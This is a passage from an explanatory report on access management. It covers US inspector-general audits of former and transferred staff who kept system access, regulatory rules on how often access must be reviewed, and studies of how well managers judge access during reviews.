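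As a backstop, the company can set each contractor's account to expire when the contract ends and name an employee who must confirm any extension. A contractor who leaves halfway through a two-year contract could still have access for another year, so accounts for long contracts need earlier expiry dates.

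## What auditors found when they checked movers and leavers

The best public evidence on how well organizations remove access comes from US inspectors general, who audit government departments from within but independently of their management. They can check whether people who have left an agency still have working accounts. They can also question the staff responsible, so their reports often explain why an account stayed open. Companies run similar checks but rarely publish the results.

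### Accounts that stayed open after the last day

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) has audited access at five of the department's agencies. Its 2022 report, *USCIS Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems*, covers US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which decides applications for citizenship and permanent residence. In a statistical sample of people who left during the 2021 fiscal year, 98 of 297 still had network access more than 24 hours after departing.

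DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023) reports that 75% of the leavers' accounts the auditors examined at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) stayed active after the leaver's last workday. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the auditors found the same problem for 159 of 190 leavers (84%), according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds*.

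Customs and Border Protection (CBP) seems to have done better. Jamison (2026), in *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control*, reports that the agency did not promptly close 20% of the sampled employee accounts. The counts and the three-day limit in the table come from a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *Hundreds of Separated CBP Contractors Still Have System Access, OIG Finds* (2026), which gives the same percentages.

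| Agency | Leavers checked | When an account counted as late | Late accounts | Open much longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USCIS, 2022 | 297 | More than 24 hours after departure | 98 (33%) | 48 for at least 22 days |
| FEMA, 2023 | about 350 | After the last workday | 263 (75%) | – |
| ICE, 2023 | 190 | After the last workday | 159 (84%) | 25 for at least 45 days |
| CBP employees, 2026 | 365 | Not closed promptly (limit of 3 days) | 72 (20%) | – |

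The audits used different tests, so the drop from 84% to 20% is not evidence of progress. If an administrator closes an account the morning after someone's last day, it counts as late at FEMA and ICE but on time at USCIS and CBP. Accounts that stay open for weeks are a better basis for comparison. At USCIS, 16% of the sampled accounts were still open after 22 days, and at ICE, 13% were still open after 45 days, so the two agencies were much closer than 33% and 84% suggest.

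The latest of the five audits found that the Transportation Security Administration didn't consistently disable leavers' accounts either (Wilkinson, 2026, *TSA’s weak IT access controls increased likelihood of ‘catastrophic damage,’ watchdog finds*). The auditors blamed staff shortages, lack of time and inadequate policies.

### Requests that nobody filed

At USCIS, a supervisor has to report each departure to an exit clearance officer, who files a request for the IT service desk to close the person's accounts. The desk generally closed accounts on time when it received proper notice. For 83 of the 98 late accounts (about 85%), it had received no notice, late notice or incorrect notice. Administrators told Bauer and colleagues about the same problem at universities and non-profits, but the interviews couldn't show how much of the delay it caused.

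FEMA had introduced a system in 2019 for supervisors to schedule the removal of a person's access on their last workday, but many supervisors didn't use it. HSToday reported that automated backup controls eventually closed 214 of the 263 late accounts, after events such as a change in the person's pay status or the deactivation of their identity card.

USCIS and ICE relied on inactivity limits of 30 and 45 days, respectively, as their backup. An inactivity limit closes accounts that nobody uses, but every sign-in restarts the clock. If a former employee or a thief signs in once a week, the account stays open indefinitely. ICE's script also did not close the 25 accounts that were still open 45 days after their owners left. The script may have failed, or someone may have signed in after the owners left.

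USCIS's human resources officials had no adequate way to identify managers who failed to report a departure. In response to the audit, the agency planned to compare its personnel reports with the exit requests it had received and email the supervisors whose requests were missing. Any organization with a reliable payroll could run the same check with little effort, but it would find unreported departures only after the employees had left.

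### Staff who changed jobs

The findings on transfers are more limited. DHS OIG identified 864 people who moved between USCIS offices in fiscal year 2021 without anyone formally tracking whether their access was still appropriate. Human resources produced a list of all transfers every two weeks but didn't use it to check that supervisors had reviewed the access. The agency had known about the gap since an internal review in May 2017 and planned to close it by May 2022, but still hadn't done so by that August.

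FEMA couldn't show that it had removed unneeded access for 2,797 people who changed offices between October 2020 and January 2022. ICE had no policy or process for working out which access changes a move required. The two counts, 864 and 2,797, include everyone whose access the agencies couldn't show they had checked, so some of these people may have had no unneeded access to remove.

Auditors at CBP found that 615 employees, or 17% of the 3,697 who transferred within the agency, kept access they no longer needed, according to Bureaucracy Times. The offices with the most sensitive work, including intelligence and the Border Patrol, accounted for 531 of the 615.

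When a supervisor records a transfer in advance, CBP's software by default removes the employee's existing access on the transfer date, except for what the new position requires. If the supervisor enters the record after that date, the software removes nothing, because CBP didn't want it to delete access that the employee had just received for the new job.

The worry is reasonable, but the solution is poor. The software could instead remove only permissions that predate the move and that nobody has reapproved since. It would need an accurate history of each person's access, like the change histories that Kern and co-authors used to look for excess permissions. CBP may not have such a history, because it told the auditors that it had trouble tracking changes in account access over time, according to FedScoop's *CBP begins IT access control overhaul after watchdog finds vulnerabilities*.

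Still, the auditors counted only 17% of CBP's transferred employees as having unneeded access. That is lower than one would expect from an organization that rarely removes access, and it suggests that automatic removal works when supervisors report moves on time. The other agencies have no equivalent figure, so the comparison is loose.

The agencies have been slow to fix these problems. HSToday reported that 24 of the 27 recommendations from the first three audits were still open when DHS OIG summarized them in January 2024. DHS OIG has since closed the one about transfers at USCIS. In December 2025, it listed six of FEMA's ten as open, including those on transfers and on supervisors who don't schedule removals. In April 2026, it listed four of ICE's seven as open, including those on leavers and transfers, although ICE had intended to finish by July 2024.

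Auditors can close a recommendation without repeating their test. For transfers at USCIS, they asked for documents showing that the agency had defined the types of transfer and was completing the required reviews. Such documents are useful evidence that a process exists, but they don't provide a new error rate.

### Contractors and employees on paid leave

CBP was late in closing the accounts of 1,208 of 8,013 departed contractors, or 15%. For 623 of these, the separation record was dated more than 30 days after the person left. Software that relied only on that record would have left those accounts open for more than 30 days, even if it worked perfectly.

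The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, had a similar problem with its records. In April 2023, its personnel system listed 18,454 contractor employees as active. The agency's auditor, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), compared the list with current contracts and found that 1,821 of those people, or 10%, no longer worked on any contract (*Former Contractor Employees Retained Access to IRS Facilities, Systems, and Equipment*, 2024).

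In October 2023, TIGTA found active network access for only 15 of the 1,821 people, 12 of whom could also reach systems with sensitive data. It couldn't check 299 of the 1,821 because the IRS was unable to find their identification numbers. About 1% of the 1,522 people it could check therefore had active access, so the 10% figure measures bad records. The rest of those checked had either never had network access or lost it some other way.

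The records were poor partly because the IRS relied on the officials who oversee contracts to enter departures by hand, and it did not automatically compare its personnel list with its contracts. It began a clean-up, but by January 2024 it had corrected only 37 of the 72 cases that TIGTA sampled. The IRS has since turned on emails that warn these officials 30, 60 and 90 days before a contract ends.

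In 2025 the IRS had a much larger lapse with its own employees. Nearly 21,500 of them were on administrative leave because they had accepted an offer to resign later. About 17,000, or 79%, still had access to the network in June 2025, and more than 14,000 could use at least one sensitive system. None had a legitimate business reason for this access. The IRS had good cause to be careful, since a contractor had admitted in 2023 to taking the tax information of thousands of wealthy people.

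Employees use identity cards to enter buildings and sign in to computers, but the IRS initially had no policy on collecting or disabling the cards of people on administrative leave. These people had stopped working but were still employed, so a process that waits for the end of employment would have treated them as ordinary staff. Missing paperwork from individual supervisors is unlikely to explain a failure on this scale.

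### Accounts beyond the network login

Closing a person's network account can leave their other accounts open. TIGTA found that 279 people listed as separated in the IRS's own access system still had access to at least one sensitive system in July 2023, The Blaze reported. The IRS had removed network access for all of them and argued that this reduced the risk without eliminating it. That seems right as long as the network is the only way to reach those systems.

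That defence doesn't work for online services outside the network. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inspector general's *Audit of the FTC’s Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) examined 20 of the 134 full-time employees who left in the 2024 fiscal year. The FTC was late closing 5 of 13 accounts with Westlaw, a legal research service, and 1 of 3 with PACER, which provides federal court records. The delays ranged from 8 to 59 days. The harm may be mostly financial, as a Westlaw subscription costs the agency about $1,204 per employee a year. The auditors chose the 20 employees by judgement, not at random, so these proportions don't apply to all 134.

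All 20 cases were still open in the FTC's tracking software because each had at least one unfinished task, and nobody was responsible for seeing a case through to the end. In 10 of 12 cases, staff had marked the return of office keys as complete before the keys came back. They did so because the FTC also used the software to count current employees, and open tasks made the count wrong. Staff kept separate logs of the keys and have since stopped closing tasks early.

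Homeland Security had the reverse problem with identity cards. According to The Intercept (2022), some officials revoked cards but deliberately left the revocation date blank, because entering it made reports so large that the system slowed down. The auditors couldn't establish whether officials had revoked all the cards. FEDagent's *DHS Lags on Deactivating Access for Former Employees, Contractors* notes that audits in 2007, 2010 and 2018 had also found weaknesses in how the department handled the cards. Anyone using such records to measure performance can mistake a clerical shortcut for a security failure, or the reverse.

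### Powerful accounts open to the wrong people

The auditors also looked at privileged accounts, which can change other people's accounts or a system's security settings. USCIS requires an annual review of each one. DHS OIG found 599 people whose privileged accounts had not had this review, including 143 with no formal review in at least nine years. Of 112 service accounts it tested, 84 had gone more than a year without a review and 8 more than five years. The agency's access software could handle reviews of ordinary accounts but not of privileged or service accounts, so the accounts that could do more damage were reviewed less.

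At USCIS, 338 service accounts had passwords that nobody had changed for over five years, so people who had left in the meantime might still know them.

The most alarming finding at CBP was that all of its more than 76,000 network users had access to a highly privileged service account, through which they could change passwords, alter permissions and take over accounts with sensitive data. This had little to do with privilege creep, since a misconfiguration gave everyone the access at once, rather than users accumulating it over several jobs. CBP revoked the access, and DHS OIG closed the related recommendation.

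Better handling of joiners, movers and leavers would not have prevented this, since new employees had the excess access from their first day. Comparing employees with one another wouldn't have revealed it either, because everyone had it. In a smaller case at USCIS, 61 users could reset the password of a powerful service account. They had inherited the right by mistake, and the agency didn't know. To find such errors, someone has to start from the powerful account and check who can reach it.

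### How often anyone uses leftover access

Most of these audits tested whether an account was open, and an open account may go unused until someone closes it. The FTC's auditors found no security incidents caused by the weaknesses they described, but they looked at only 20 departures.

The IRS provides some direct evidence about whether leavers use access they should have lost. It let some employees work on their own phones and other devices, and it failed to remove this access for 23 of 52 participants who left between February and July 2025. According to MeriTalk, IRS officials gave TIGTA evidence that none of the 23 had used the network after leaving. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because even if one in ten such leavers signed in again, there would be about a 9% chance that nobody in a group of 23 did.

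Former employees give a different impression when surveyed. *Former workers' lingering workplace access leaves employers at risk* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey by Augmentt, a technology vendor, of 1,007 people who had left a job in the past three years. 44% said they could still get into company systems, and 64% of those hadn't told their employer. Many presumably learned they still had access by trying to sign in or seeing that an app still worked, which is much less serious than stealing data.

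The survey doesn't show whether private companies do better or worse than federal agencies. It relies on memory, and people who never tried their old login may not know whether it still worked. The audited agencies are also unusual in having large workforces, many contractors and stricter deadlines than most companies set.

The open accounts could do harm even if misuse were rare. If one in a thousand of the IRS employees who kept network access while on leave had misused it, that would have been 17 people.

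## Planning and running an access review

Organizations usually run access reviews because a regulator or auditor expects them to. A review is therefore meant both to remove the excess access that the joiner-mover-leaver process missed and to prove that the organization looked for it, which is much easier.

### Who requires reviews, and how often

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). *Section 500.7* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations applies to financial companies regulated by New York state, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets detailed rules for financial companies in the European Union. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, covers health care providers and insurers.

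| Rule | Longest permitted gap between reviews |
|---|---|
| PCI DSS | 6 months for user accounts; the company sets the interval for service accounts |
| New York's financial rule | 1 year |
| DORA rules | 1 year; 6 months for systems that support critical or important functions |
| Germany's former bank rule | 6 months for the most critical permissions, 1 year for important ones, 3 years for the rest |
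| NIST's catalogue | Set by each organization |
| HIPAA | No fixed interval |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | No mention of access reviews |

The PCI rule became mandatory after 31 March 2025. It covers suppliers' accounts as well as employees'. Management has to acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate, so a company can't count a manager's silence as approval. Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security* reports that the same version of the standard was still current in June 2026, when the council invited comments on it.

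Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, dropped the intervals for access reviews from its minimum requirements for risk management at banks, *MaRisk vom 30.06.2026* (2026), probably because DORA already applied directly. PayTechLaw's *9th MaRisk Amendment and DORA* describes the draft as aligning the German framework with the EU rules. In their briefing on the revision, *Die 10. MaRisk* (2026), the Deutsche Bundesbank and BaFin promised fewer checklists but denied that they had lowered their requirements in general.

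The old German rule set review intervals by permission, while the EU rule sets them by system, so some reviews are now required more often and others less often. Banks could once leave an ordinary permission unreviewed for three years, but now they must review it every year. They used to have to review an administrator's rights in a less important system every six months, but the EU rule requires only a yearly review.

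Many companies review access because of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, although the Act doesn't explicitly require it. The Act requires the management of companies listed in the United States to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion. One control at Ruth's company is that nobody can both enter an invoice and approve its payment. The auditor wants evidence that this was true in the accounting software all year, not just in the policy. A signed review of who had which access is fairly easy to produce, and a company that repeats it every quarter can show that it looked for mistakes several times before the accounts closed.

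Fear of failing an audit can also make reviews more frequent. Baumer and colleagues report that some organizations review access every quarter instead of once a year, in case too few managers take part in one of the reviews. In a large organization, the next review may begin before the last one has finished.

### Choosing the systems and permissions

GitLab, a software company, publishes its *Access Review Procedure*. The company chooses which systems to review partly by how critical they are to the business and whether they affect an external certification. It reviews all users of systems relevant to Sarbanes-Oxley every quarter, and all users of payment-card systems at least every six months. For other systems in scope, it reviews ordinary users at intervals ranging from six months to three years. It checks privileged users and leavers' accounts quarterly.

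Owners of systems outside the scope are only encouraged to check once a year for accounts belonging to people who have left. A review has to limit its scope, but doing so can exclude systems where old access accumulates. The invoice archive at Ruth's company is not critical to anything, but it contains years of suppliers' bank details.

Within a system, the company can review every permission or concentrate on some of them. The analyst firm KuppingerCole recommends shorter cycles for risky permissions and "differential" reviews, which cover only what has changed since last time. Differential reviews save a lot of work, but they can miss privilege creep entirely, because old permissions like Ruth's haven't changed. A differential review should therefore treat a job move as a change to all of the person's permissions, and the company still needs an occasional full review for people whose duties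 shifted without a recorded move.

Reviews can also follow events, such as a reorganization or a security incident. The PCI Security Standards Council advises companies to check access again whenever someone's responsibilities change. That is good advice, but such a review needs somebody to report the event, and missing reports caused most of the late account closures at US Citizenship and Immigration Services. Reviews scheduled for fixed dates don't depend on these reports.

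How often to hold the fixed review depends on how careful it is. Suppose a permission becomes unnecessary at a random time, and a review every *T* months has probability *p* of catching it. On average, the permission stays in place for *T*(1/*p* − 1/2) months after that. A yearly review that catches 90% of unneeded permissions leaves them in place for about 7 months, while a quarterly review that catches 20% leaves them for more than 13. The real gap is probably wider, because a manager who approved a permission last quarter is likely to approve it again.

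### Listing who holds what

The list of permissions should come from the system under review. A list from the software that handles access requests shows what people should have, so it will miss anything an administrator granted directly. GitLab asks for a system-generated list and proof of how someone produced it, such as the database query, a row count and screenshots with the computer's clock visible. This proof matters because even a careful review won't cover accounts missing from the list.

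The list also goes out of date as people join, move and leave. GitLab aims to complete every step within a month of exporting the list.

Most exports are unreadable to the managers who have to judge them. Someone has to translate each technical name into a description of what the holder can do, and it helps to add why the person has the permission and when they last used it. Part of the list for Ruth, now a team leader in finance, might look like this:

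| Name in the system | Plain description | Reason for the grant | Last used |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP_PMT_REL | Approve payments to suppliers | Team leader role | Yesterday |
| VND_MST_W | Change suppliers' bank details | Purchasing role | 3 weeks ago |
| AP_INV_CRT | Enter supplier invoices | Accounts payable role | 2 years ago |
| ARC2_R_ALL | Read all invoices in the old archive | Archive project | 3 years ago |

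If Ruth's manager saw only the technical names, they would probably approve all four permissions. With the descriptions, the manager can see that Ruth can change a supplier's bank details and then approve a payment to that supplier. The date of last use is misleading here because it makes the most dangerous leftover permission look necessary.

GitLab's list of useful fields includes the level of access and the dates the account was created and last used, but not a plain description of the permission or the reason it was granted. Writing descriptions is slow, so a large company would have to start with the sensitive permissions and those that many people hold.

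### Choosing the reviewers

Line managers are usually a better choice than system owners for reviewing ordinary access, provided the permissions are described clearly enough for them to understand. Ruth's manager knows what she does all day and can see all of her access together. The owner of the purchasing database understands its permissions but may never have met her, and wouldn't know that she also approves payments in the accounting software.

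The riskiest permissions are worth checking with both the line manager and the system owner. Service accounts have no line manager, so their reviews should go to the system owner or whoever is responsible for the program. Nobody should review their own access, which can happen by accident when a system's owner also uses it.

GitLab involves the system owner, the manager or both, depending on how many users a system has. If a reviewer flags access for removal or can't tell whether it is appropriate, someone must first check with the employee's manager, within seven calendar days. If the manager and the reviewer still disagree by then, GitLab removes the access. If waiting is too risky, GitLab revokes the access immediately, and the employee can request it again.

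The seven-day rule is useful because it settles disagreements in favour of removal. Without it, a manager could keep a permission in place just by continuing to argue. The rule also gives the manager time to catch a mistake before it stops someone's work.

The number of decisions limits what any reviewer can do. Kern and colleagues found an average of about 345 permissions per user at the financial company. At that average, a manager with ten staff would face 3,450 decisions, which would take more than nine hours per review at ten seconds each. Asking about roles instead of individual permissions makes the list much shorter, but then someone else has to check what each role contains, because a manager who confirms that Ruth needs the team leader role hasn't confirmed that the role is free of permissions she shouldn't have.

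SecurityWeek's *Your Line of Business Hates Access Certifications*, an opinion column, argues that companies automated access reviews mainly for the benefit of their IT departments. Some disabled the "select all" button to make careless approval more tedious. The column recommends listing the riskiest items first, including sensitive permissions and accounts that nobody has used for a year. This seems sensible, since managers will probably stop paying attention before they reach the end of the list.

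### Collecting answers and dealing with silence

Reviewers at GitLab have ten business days to finish reviews that will serve as audit evidence. They get reminders five, three and two days before the deadline, and the last one also goes to their manager. If the review is incomplete on the due date, the case goes to the chief information security officer.

The company has to decide in advance what happens to review items that nobody answers. Leaving the access in place avoids disruption, but it rewards managers for ignoring the review. Removing it gives managers a reason to respond, but it penalizes the employee for the manager's delay. For most office systems, a good compromise is to suspend the access in a way that lets an administrator restore it within minutes. Suspension is too risky for service accounts, because one unanswered item could stop the payroll.

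GitLab's procedure has a line that provides for removing access if a review isn't complete within ten days, but it's unclear whether that line is in force. It is wrapped in the marks that GitLab's software uses to show deleted text, which some writers also use for emphasis. The escalation to the security chief applies either way.

### Removing the access and checking that it is gone

After a reviewer decides to revoke a permission, someone still has to remove it. At GitLab, the compliance team can't remove access itself. It opens a request for each removal, and the system owner or IT operations makes the change. This separates the people who check the work from those who do it, but requests can get lost in the handover.

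After the change, GitLab requires evidence from the system, such as a screenshot or a new user list. A new list is better because it covers every removal at once and can show redundant copies of a permission that a screenshot of one removed role would not.

GitLab may also check whether the person used the access after they should have lost it, which it calls a "lookback". It does this, for example, when a former employee still has an account or someone held permissions that conflicted with their job. The simplest check is the date of the last sign-in. That works well for former employees, but current employees sign in every day for legitimate reasons, so someone has to examine what the employee did. GitLab can skip the lookback in harmless cases, such as a transfer between departments whose duties don't conflict.

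The ten business days for decisions and seven days for validation take up about three weeks of the month, leaving a little over a week for removals, lookbacks and final checks. GitLab requires all of this to be finished by the end of the quarter under audit, so any permission identified for removal must be gone by then.

The final file should let an outsider reconstruct the review. It should include the original list and proof that it was complete, each decision with the reviewer's name and the date, the removal requests, the new list, and the results of any lookbacks.

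### How a review can pass an audit and change nothing

Suppose a company has 50,000 permissions in force, of which 10,000 are excessive. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's review covers systems with 30,000 permissions, including 6,000 of the excessive ones. Every manager responds on time, and they ask for 600 permissions to be revoked, all of them excessive. Administrators close all 600 requests but remove only 450 permissions. Within a month, 90 of the removed permissions are back.

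The company can report that managers completed 100% of their decisions and administrators closed 100% of the requests. But the review removed only 360 excessive permissions, or 3.6% of all the excessive ones. The share of permissions that were excessive fell from 20% to 19.4%.

Each loss has an ordinary cause. The company may have left out systems because its review software couldn't connect to them, as happened at USCIS with privileged and service accounts. Managers may approve everything to get back to their work, for reasons that go beyond how the company organizes the review. Administrators may close a request before doing the work, much as Federal Trade Commission staff recorded keys as returned before receiving them.

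An employee may ask for removed access back, and a manager who has forgotten the review may approve it. Software can also restore access. If an administrator removes a permission from Ruth's account but not from her role, the next automatic update may grant it again.

An auditor may not notice any of this. An assessor tests whether a company has met the PCI requirement for user reviews by examining its policies and the documented results and interviewing the staff responsible. A separate test covers users' actual access settings, so a thorough assessor could find permissions that should have been removed. But an assessor who tests only the review could be satisfied by complete and honest paperwork even if those permissions remain.

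Measures of completion show whether people did the steps. Measures of outcome show whether access changed, and most of them need a second look at the system:

| What can go wrong | Figure that still looks good | Measure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The review leaves out systems | All systems in scope reviewed | Share of all known systems and accounts that the review covered |
| Managers approve everything | All decisions made on time | Revocation rate and time per decision for each reviewer; whether they catch planted errors |
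| Administrators don't remove the access | All requests closed | Share of revoked permissions missing from a new system list |
| The access comes back | All removals confirmed | Share of removed permissions present again after 30 and 90 days |
| Managers revoke access that people need | High number of revocations | Share of removed permissions that people successfully request again |

To find systems missing from its reviews, a company needs a list that doesn't come from the team running them. The finance department's record of software payments is a good start, since somebody usually pays for an application even if they never told IT about it. To test whether reviewers catch errors, the company can add a fictitious employee with an obviously unsuitable permission to the review list, as long as the account doesn't exist in the real system.

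Some of these measures are ambiguous by themselves. A manager who revokes nothing may be careless or may have a team whose access is already in order. If a permission is restored after a month, the manager may have given in too easily, or removing it may have been a mistake. Setting a target for revocations would make them even harder to interpret, because managers could meet it by removing harmless permissions nobody would miss.

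The most direct test is to randomly sample permissions after the review, from every system the company knows about, and have someone investigate each one properly. In the invented company, a sample of 100 would contain about 19 excessive permissions. That sample is too small to detect the improvement from 20% to 19.4%, but it would show management that a review with perfect completion figures had left most of the problem in place.

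## How well reviewers decide

A review removes only the excess access that reviewers recognize and are willing to revoke. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) used interviews to identify five things that make this hard: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. Baumer and colleagues built their own study around the same list but replaced technical complexity with the broader "lack of knowledge". The interviews were part of a field study of 19 security practitioners. In *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, Jaferian supplemented that study with a survey of 49 more.

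Ruth's manager would probably face all five problems. The manager has several hundred permissions to check for each member of the team (scale), and many have names like AP_INV_CRT that mean little outside the IT department (lack of knowledge). The review takes time from the manager's other work every quarter (frequency). After an hour of clicking, the manager approves something by accident (human error). Ruth may also be covering for a colleague on leave, so a permission that looks wrong is necessary for another two months (exceptional cases).

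The list covers willingness less fully. In *Guiding Decisions on Authorization Policies*, Bartsch and Sasse (2012) observed that people who decide on access lean towards business or security interests, depending on their perspective and circumstances. A line manager usually leans towards business. Groll adds that revoking access can reduce productivity, which makes approval the easier choice.

At worst, managers approve everything without looking, which is known as rubber-stamping. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists this as a challenge of access reviews, along with "certification fatigue", the resistance of employees who already face repeated audits and compliance checks.

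### One quarterly review at a telecommunications company

Companies rarely publish their reviewers' decisions, but *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and two co-authors, 2021) uses the results of one quarterly review at a large European telecommunications company. The company asked 855 reviewers for 71,464 decisions on 10,891 employees and 1,623 permissions in 13 applications.

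| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Revoked | 887 | 1.2% |
| No decision | 3,461 | 4.8% |

Reviewers approved 93.9% of the items in this review, revoked 1.2%, and left 4.8% undecided for reasons such as illness or technical problems. Of the decisions they made, 98.7% were approvals. In later accounts, Baumer and colleagues give the revocation rate as 1.2%, while Kern writes that 93.9% of decisions were positive, which could be misread to mean that reviewers revoked the other 6.1%.

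The number of decisions doesn't obviously explain this. The average reviewer had 84 decisions to make, and the average employee had fewer than seven permissions under review. But some reviewers made only one decision, so others had more than 84.

Nobody measured how much excess access the company had, so we can't tell whether 1.2% is too low. Baumer and colleagues compare it with the 22.8% that their ten experts guessed for organizations in general, and conclude that reviews clearly need improvement. The 2021 paper treats the high approval rate as expected, since most permissions are correct. Earlier quarterly reviews might also have removed the obvious excess.

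An organization can't identify rubber-stampers by the approval rate either. The 855 reviewers made 887 revocations, about one each, so a manager who approved all 84 items without reading them would hardly have stood out.

### Checking approvals against other reviewers' decisions

To find wrong approvals, the researchers needed something to compare them with. The company had no list of correct answers, and only one person had decided each item, so they couldn't take a majority vote. They adapted a method from crowd labelling, in which many people each sort part of a large collection, such as photographs of galaxies. The method works in four steps:

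1. Train a separate statistical model on each reviewer's decisions. The model learns which attributes of employees and permissions, such as a job title, went with approval or revocation.
2. For each approval, run the models of all the other reviewers on the same employee and permission.
3. Give each model a weight for experience, which is higher if its reviewer has often decided on employees and permissions with the same attributes.
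4. Add up the weights of the models that predict approval and divide by the total weight. If the result is below a threshold, flag the approval as suspicious.

Suppose Ruth's manager approves her access to the old invoice archive, and only three other reviewers have models. One model, with a weight of 0.9, predicts revocation, and the other two, with weights of 0.8 and 0.1, predict approval. The score is (0.8 + 0.1) / 1.8, or 0.5, which is below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers used in their final test. With equal weights, the score would have been 0.67 and the approval would have passed.

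The researchers added the weights after their first attempt failed. Almost every model had predicted approval for almost everything, because approvals made up nearly all the training data. Many models also had to make predictions about departments and applications that their reviewers had never dealt with.

The final test covered one large application, where reviewers had approved 34,744 permissions and revoked 383. The method flagged 33 approvals, and experts from the company and its IT security partner confirmed that 30 of them were wrong.

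So the review missed some excess access, but the test gives little idea of how much. Thirty errors are less than 0.1% of the approvals, but the researchers had chosen a strict threshold to keep the experts' list short. Nobody checked a sample of the approvals that the method didn't flag. The method also can't find a mistake that everyone makes, because if all reviewers approve a certain kind of leftover permission, their models will predict approval too.

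The reasons for the errors are more informative than their number. Four of the flagged approvals were for two employees who had left the company during the previous month. Their manager knew this and marked their other permissions for removal, but nobody had told the system administrator who approved these four. Even a conscientious administrator could have made these mistakes. A working process for handling departures would have closed both accounts without waiting for a review.

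Other reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly. Reminding people to be careful would help only with these mistakes, not with the administrator's problem.

### An experiment with known answers

Baumer and colleagues used their fictitious marketing department, for which they knew the right answers, to test reviewers. They recruited 102 people at a university in Germany, mostly students of business informatics and IT security, and offered them the chance to win a €100 gift card. Each played the busy head of the department and reviewed its 160 permissions, half of which were excessive.

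Participants had a one-page description of what the department's three teams did. It included details such as that graphic designers need Photoshop and that team leads distribute bonuses. It also mentioned a trainee who had moved from graphic design to social media, which should prompt a reviewer to look for leftover access. With some thought, participants could work out every answer from this page.

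The researchers tested whether a default, a preselected answer that the reviewer can change, would improve decisions. They randomly divided the participants into three groups of 34. One group saw "approve" already selected for every permission, another saw "remove", and the third had to choose each answer without a default.

| | No default | Default of approve | Default of remove |
|---|---|---|---|
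| Permissions approved | 57.8% | 58.7% | 51.8% |
| Average time | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Excessive share afterwards | 21.0% | 20.8% | 22.9% |
| Excessive permissions revoked, out of 80 | about 60 | about 59 | about 64 |
| Needed permissions revoked, out of 80 | about 8 | about 7 | about 13 |

The last two rows follow from each group's average number of revocations and its balanced accuracy. Across all 102 participants, the share of permissions that were excessive fell from 50% to 21.6%. The average participant revoked about 61 of the 80 excessive permissions and about 9 of the 80 that people needed. All but three participants improved the state of the department's access.

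A default of "approve" saved participants 24.3% of their time, and a default of "remove" saved 16%. The groups also differed significantly in how many permissions they revoked and in how demanding and frustrating they found the task. The "remove" default led participants to revoke more of both the excessive permissions and the needed ones.

That group's excessive share of 22.9% looks inconsistent with its 64 correct revocations. The paper concludes from the higher share that the group revoked fewer excessive permissions, but the paper's other averages suggest the opposite. The share is an average of individual percentages, and one participant in the group revoked all 160 permissions, leaving none from which to calculate a percentage.

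The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But with 34 people in each, the experiment had only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 13% chance of detecting a small one, so defaults might still help or harm accuracy somewhat.

Several of the ten experts had feared that reviewers would accept whatever the software had preselected. To test this, the researchers grouped the decisions by whether the default had been right or wrong. The share of excessive permissions would have fallen to 17.8% if every default had been right and to 23.8% if every default had been wrong. Participants evidently made up their own minds most of the time, which limits the harm from bad advice but also means that perfect advice would have left many excessive permissions in place.

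Current products do more than preselect an answer. Microsoft's *access review agent* recommends approval or denial using a fixed scoring method, and a language model writes a justification. The reviewer can ask questions in a chat before making the final decision. A fluent explanation may well persuade people more than a preselected button, so the experiment is a weak guide to the effect of these explanations. If reviewers follow such recommendations more often, their decisions will depend more on how good the scoring is.

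Redesigning the review screen has also made people faster without making them much more accurate. Jaferian and colleagues concluded from their interviews that reviewers need to know about users, their jobs, their access and how that access has changed. They designed an interface, AuthzMap, and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants (Jaferian gives the number as 430). People worked more efficiently with AuthzMap in five of the seven tasks, but were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

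Like the experiment, the telecommunications study has ties to Nexis, the maker of the review software, as three of its four authors were affiliated with the company. Nexis benefits if customers believe that reviews go badly and that better software would help. Still, the finding that defaults brought no significant gain in accuracy is unlikely to help Nexis sell software, and Baumer and colleagues published their data and analysis. The 30 confirmed errors deserve a little more caution, because the experts judged them in workshops with the researchers and knew that the method had flagged them.

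### Why managers approve more than the students did

Participants without a default approved 57.8% of permissions when they should have approved 50%. Baumer and colleagues suggest that this was status-quo bias, a tendency to leave things as they are. Participants were told that employees already held the permissions and would lose any that were rejected, so approving meant changing nothing.

This could also explain why a default of "approve" made so little difference, since participants were already inclined to keep existing access. A default of "remove" would have pushed them toward removing it, because that would have required no change.

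Status-quo bias is a plausible explanation, but the experiment didn't test it. Participants also read that an employee without a necessary permission might be unable to work until a slow help-desk request restored it. They read about the security risk of excess access too, but an unsure participant could have decided that approval was less harmful. A better test would have another group set up access for the same department from scratch. If that group granted fewer permissions than the reviewers kept, status-quo bias would be the more likely cause.

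Real reviews are harder. Half the permissions in the experiment were excessive, so participants constantly came across mistakes. Their revocations also didn't affect real colleagues. In a company, a reviewer takes the blame alone for a wrong revocation but shares responsibility for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the same permission before.

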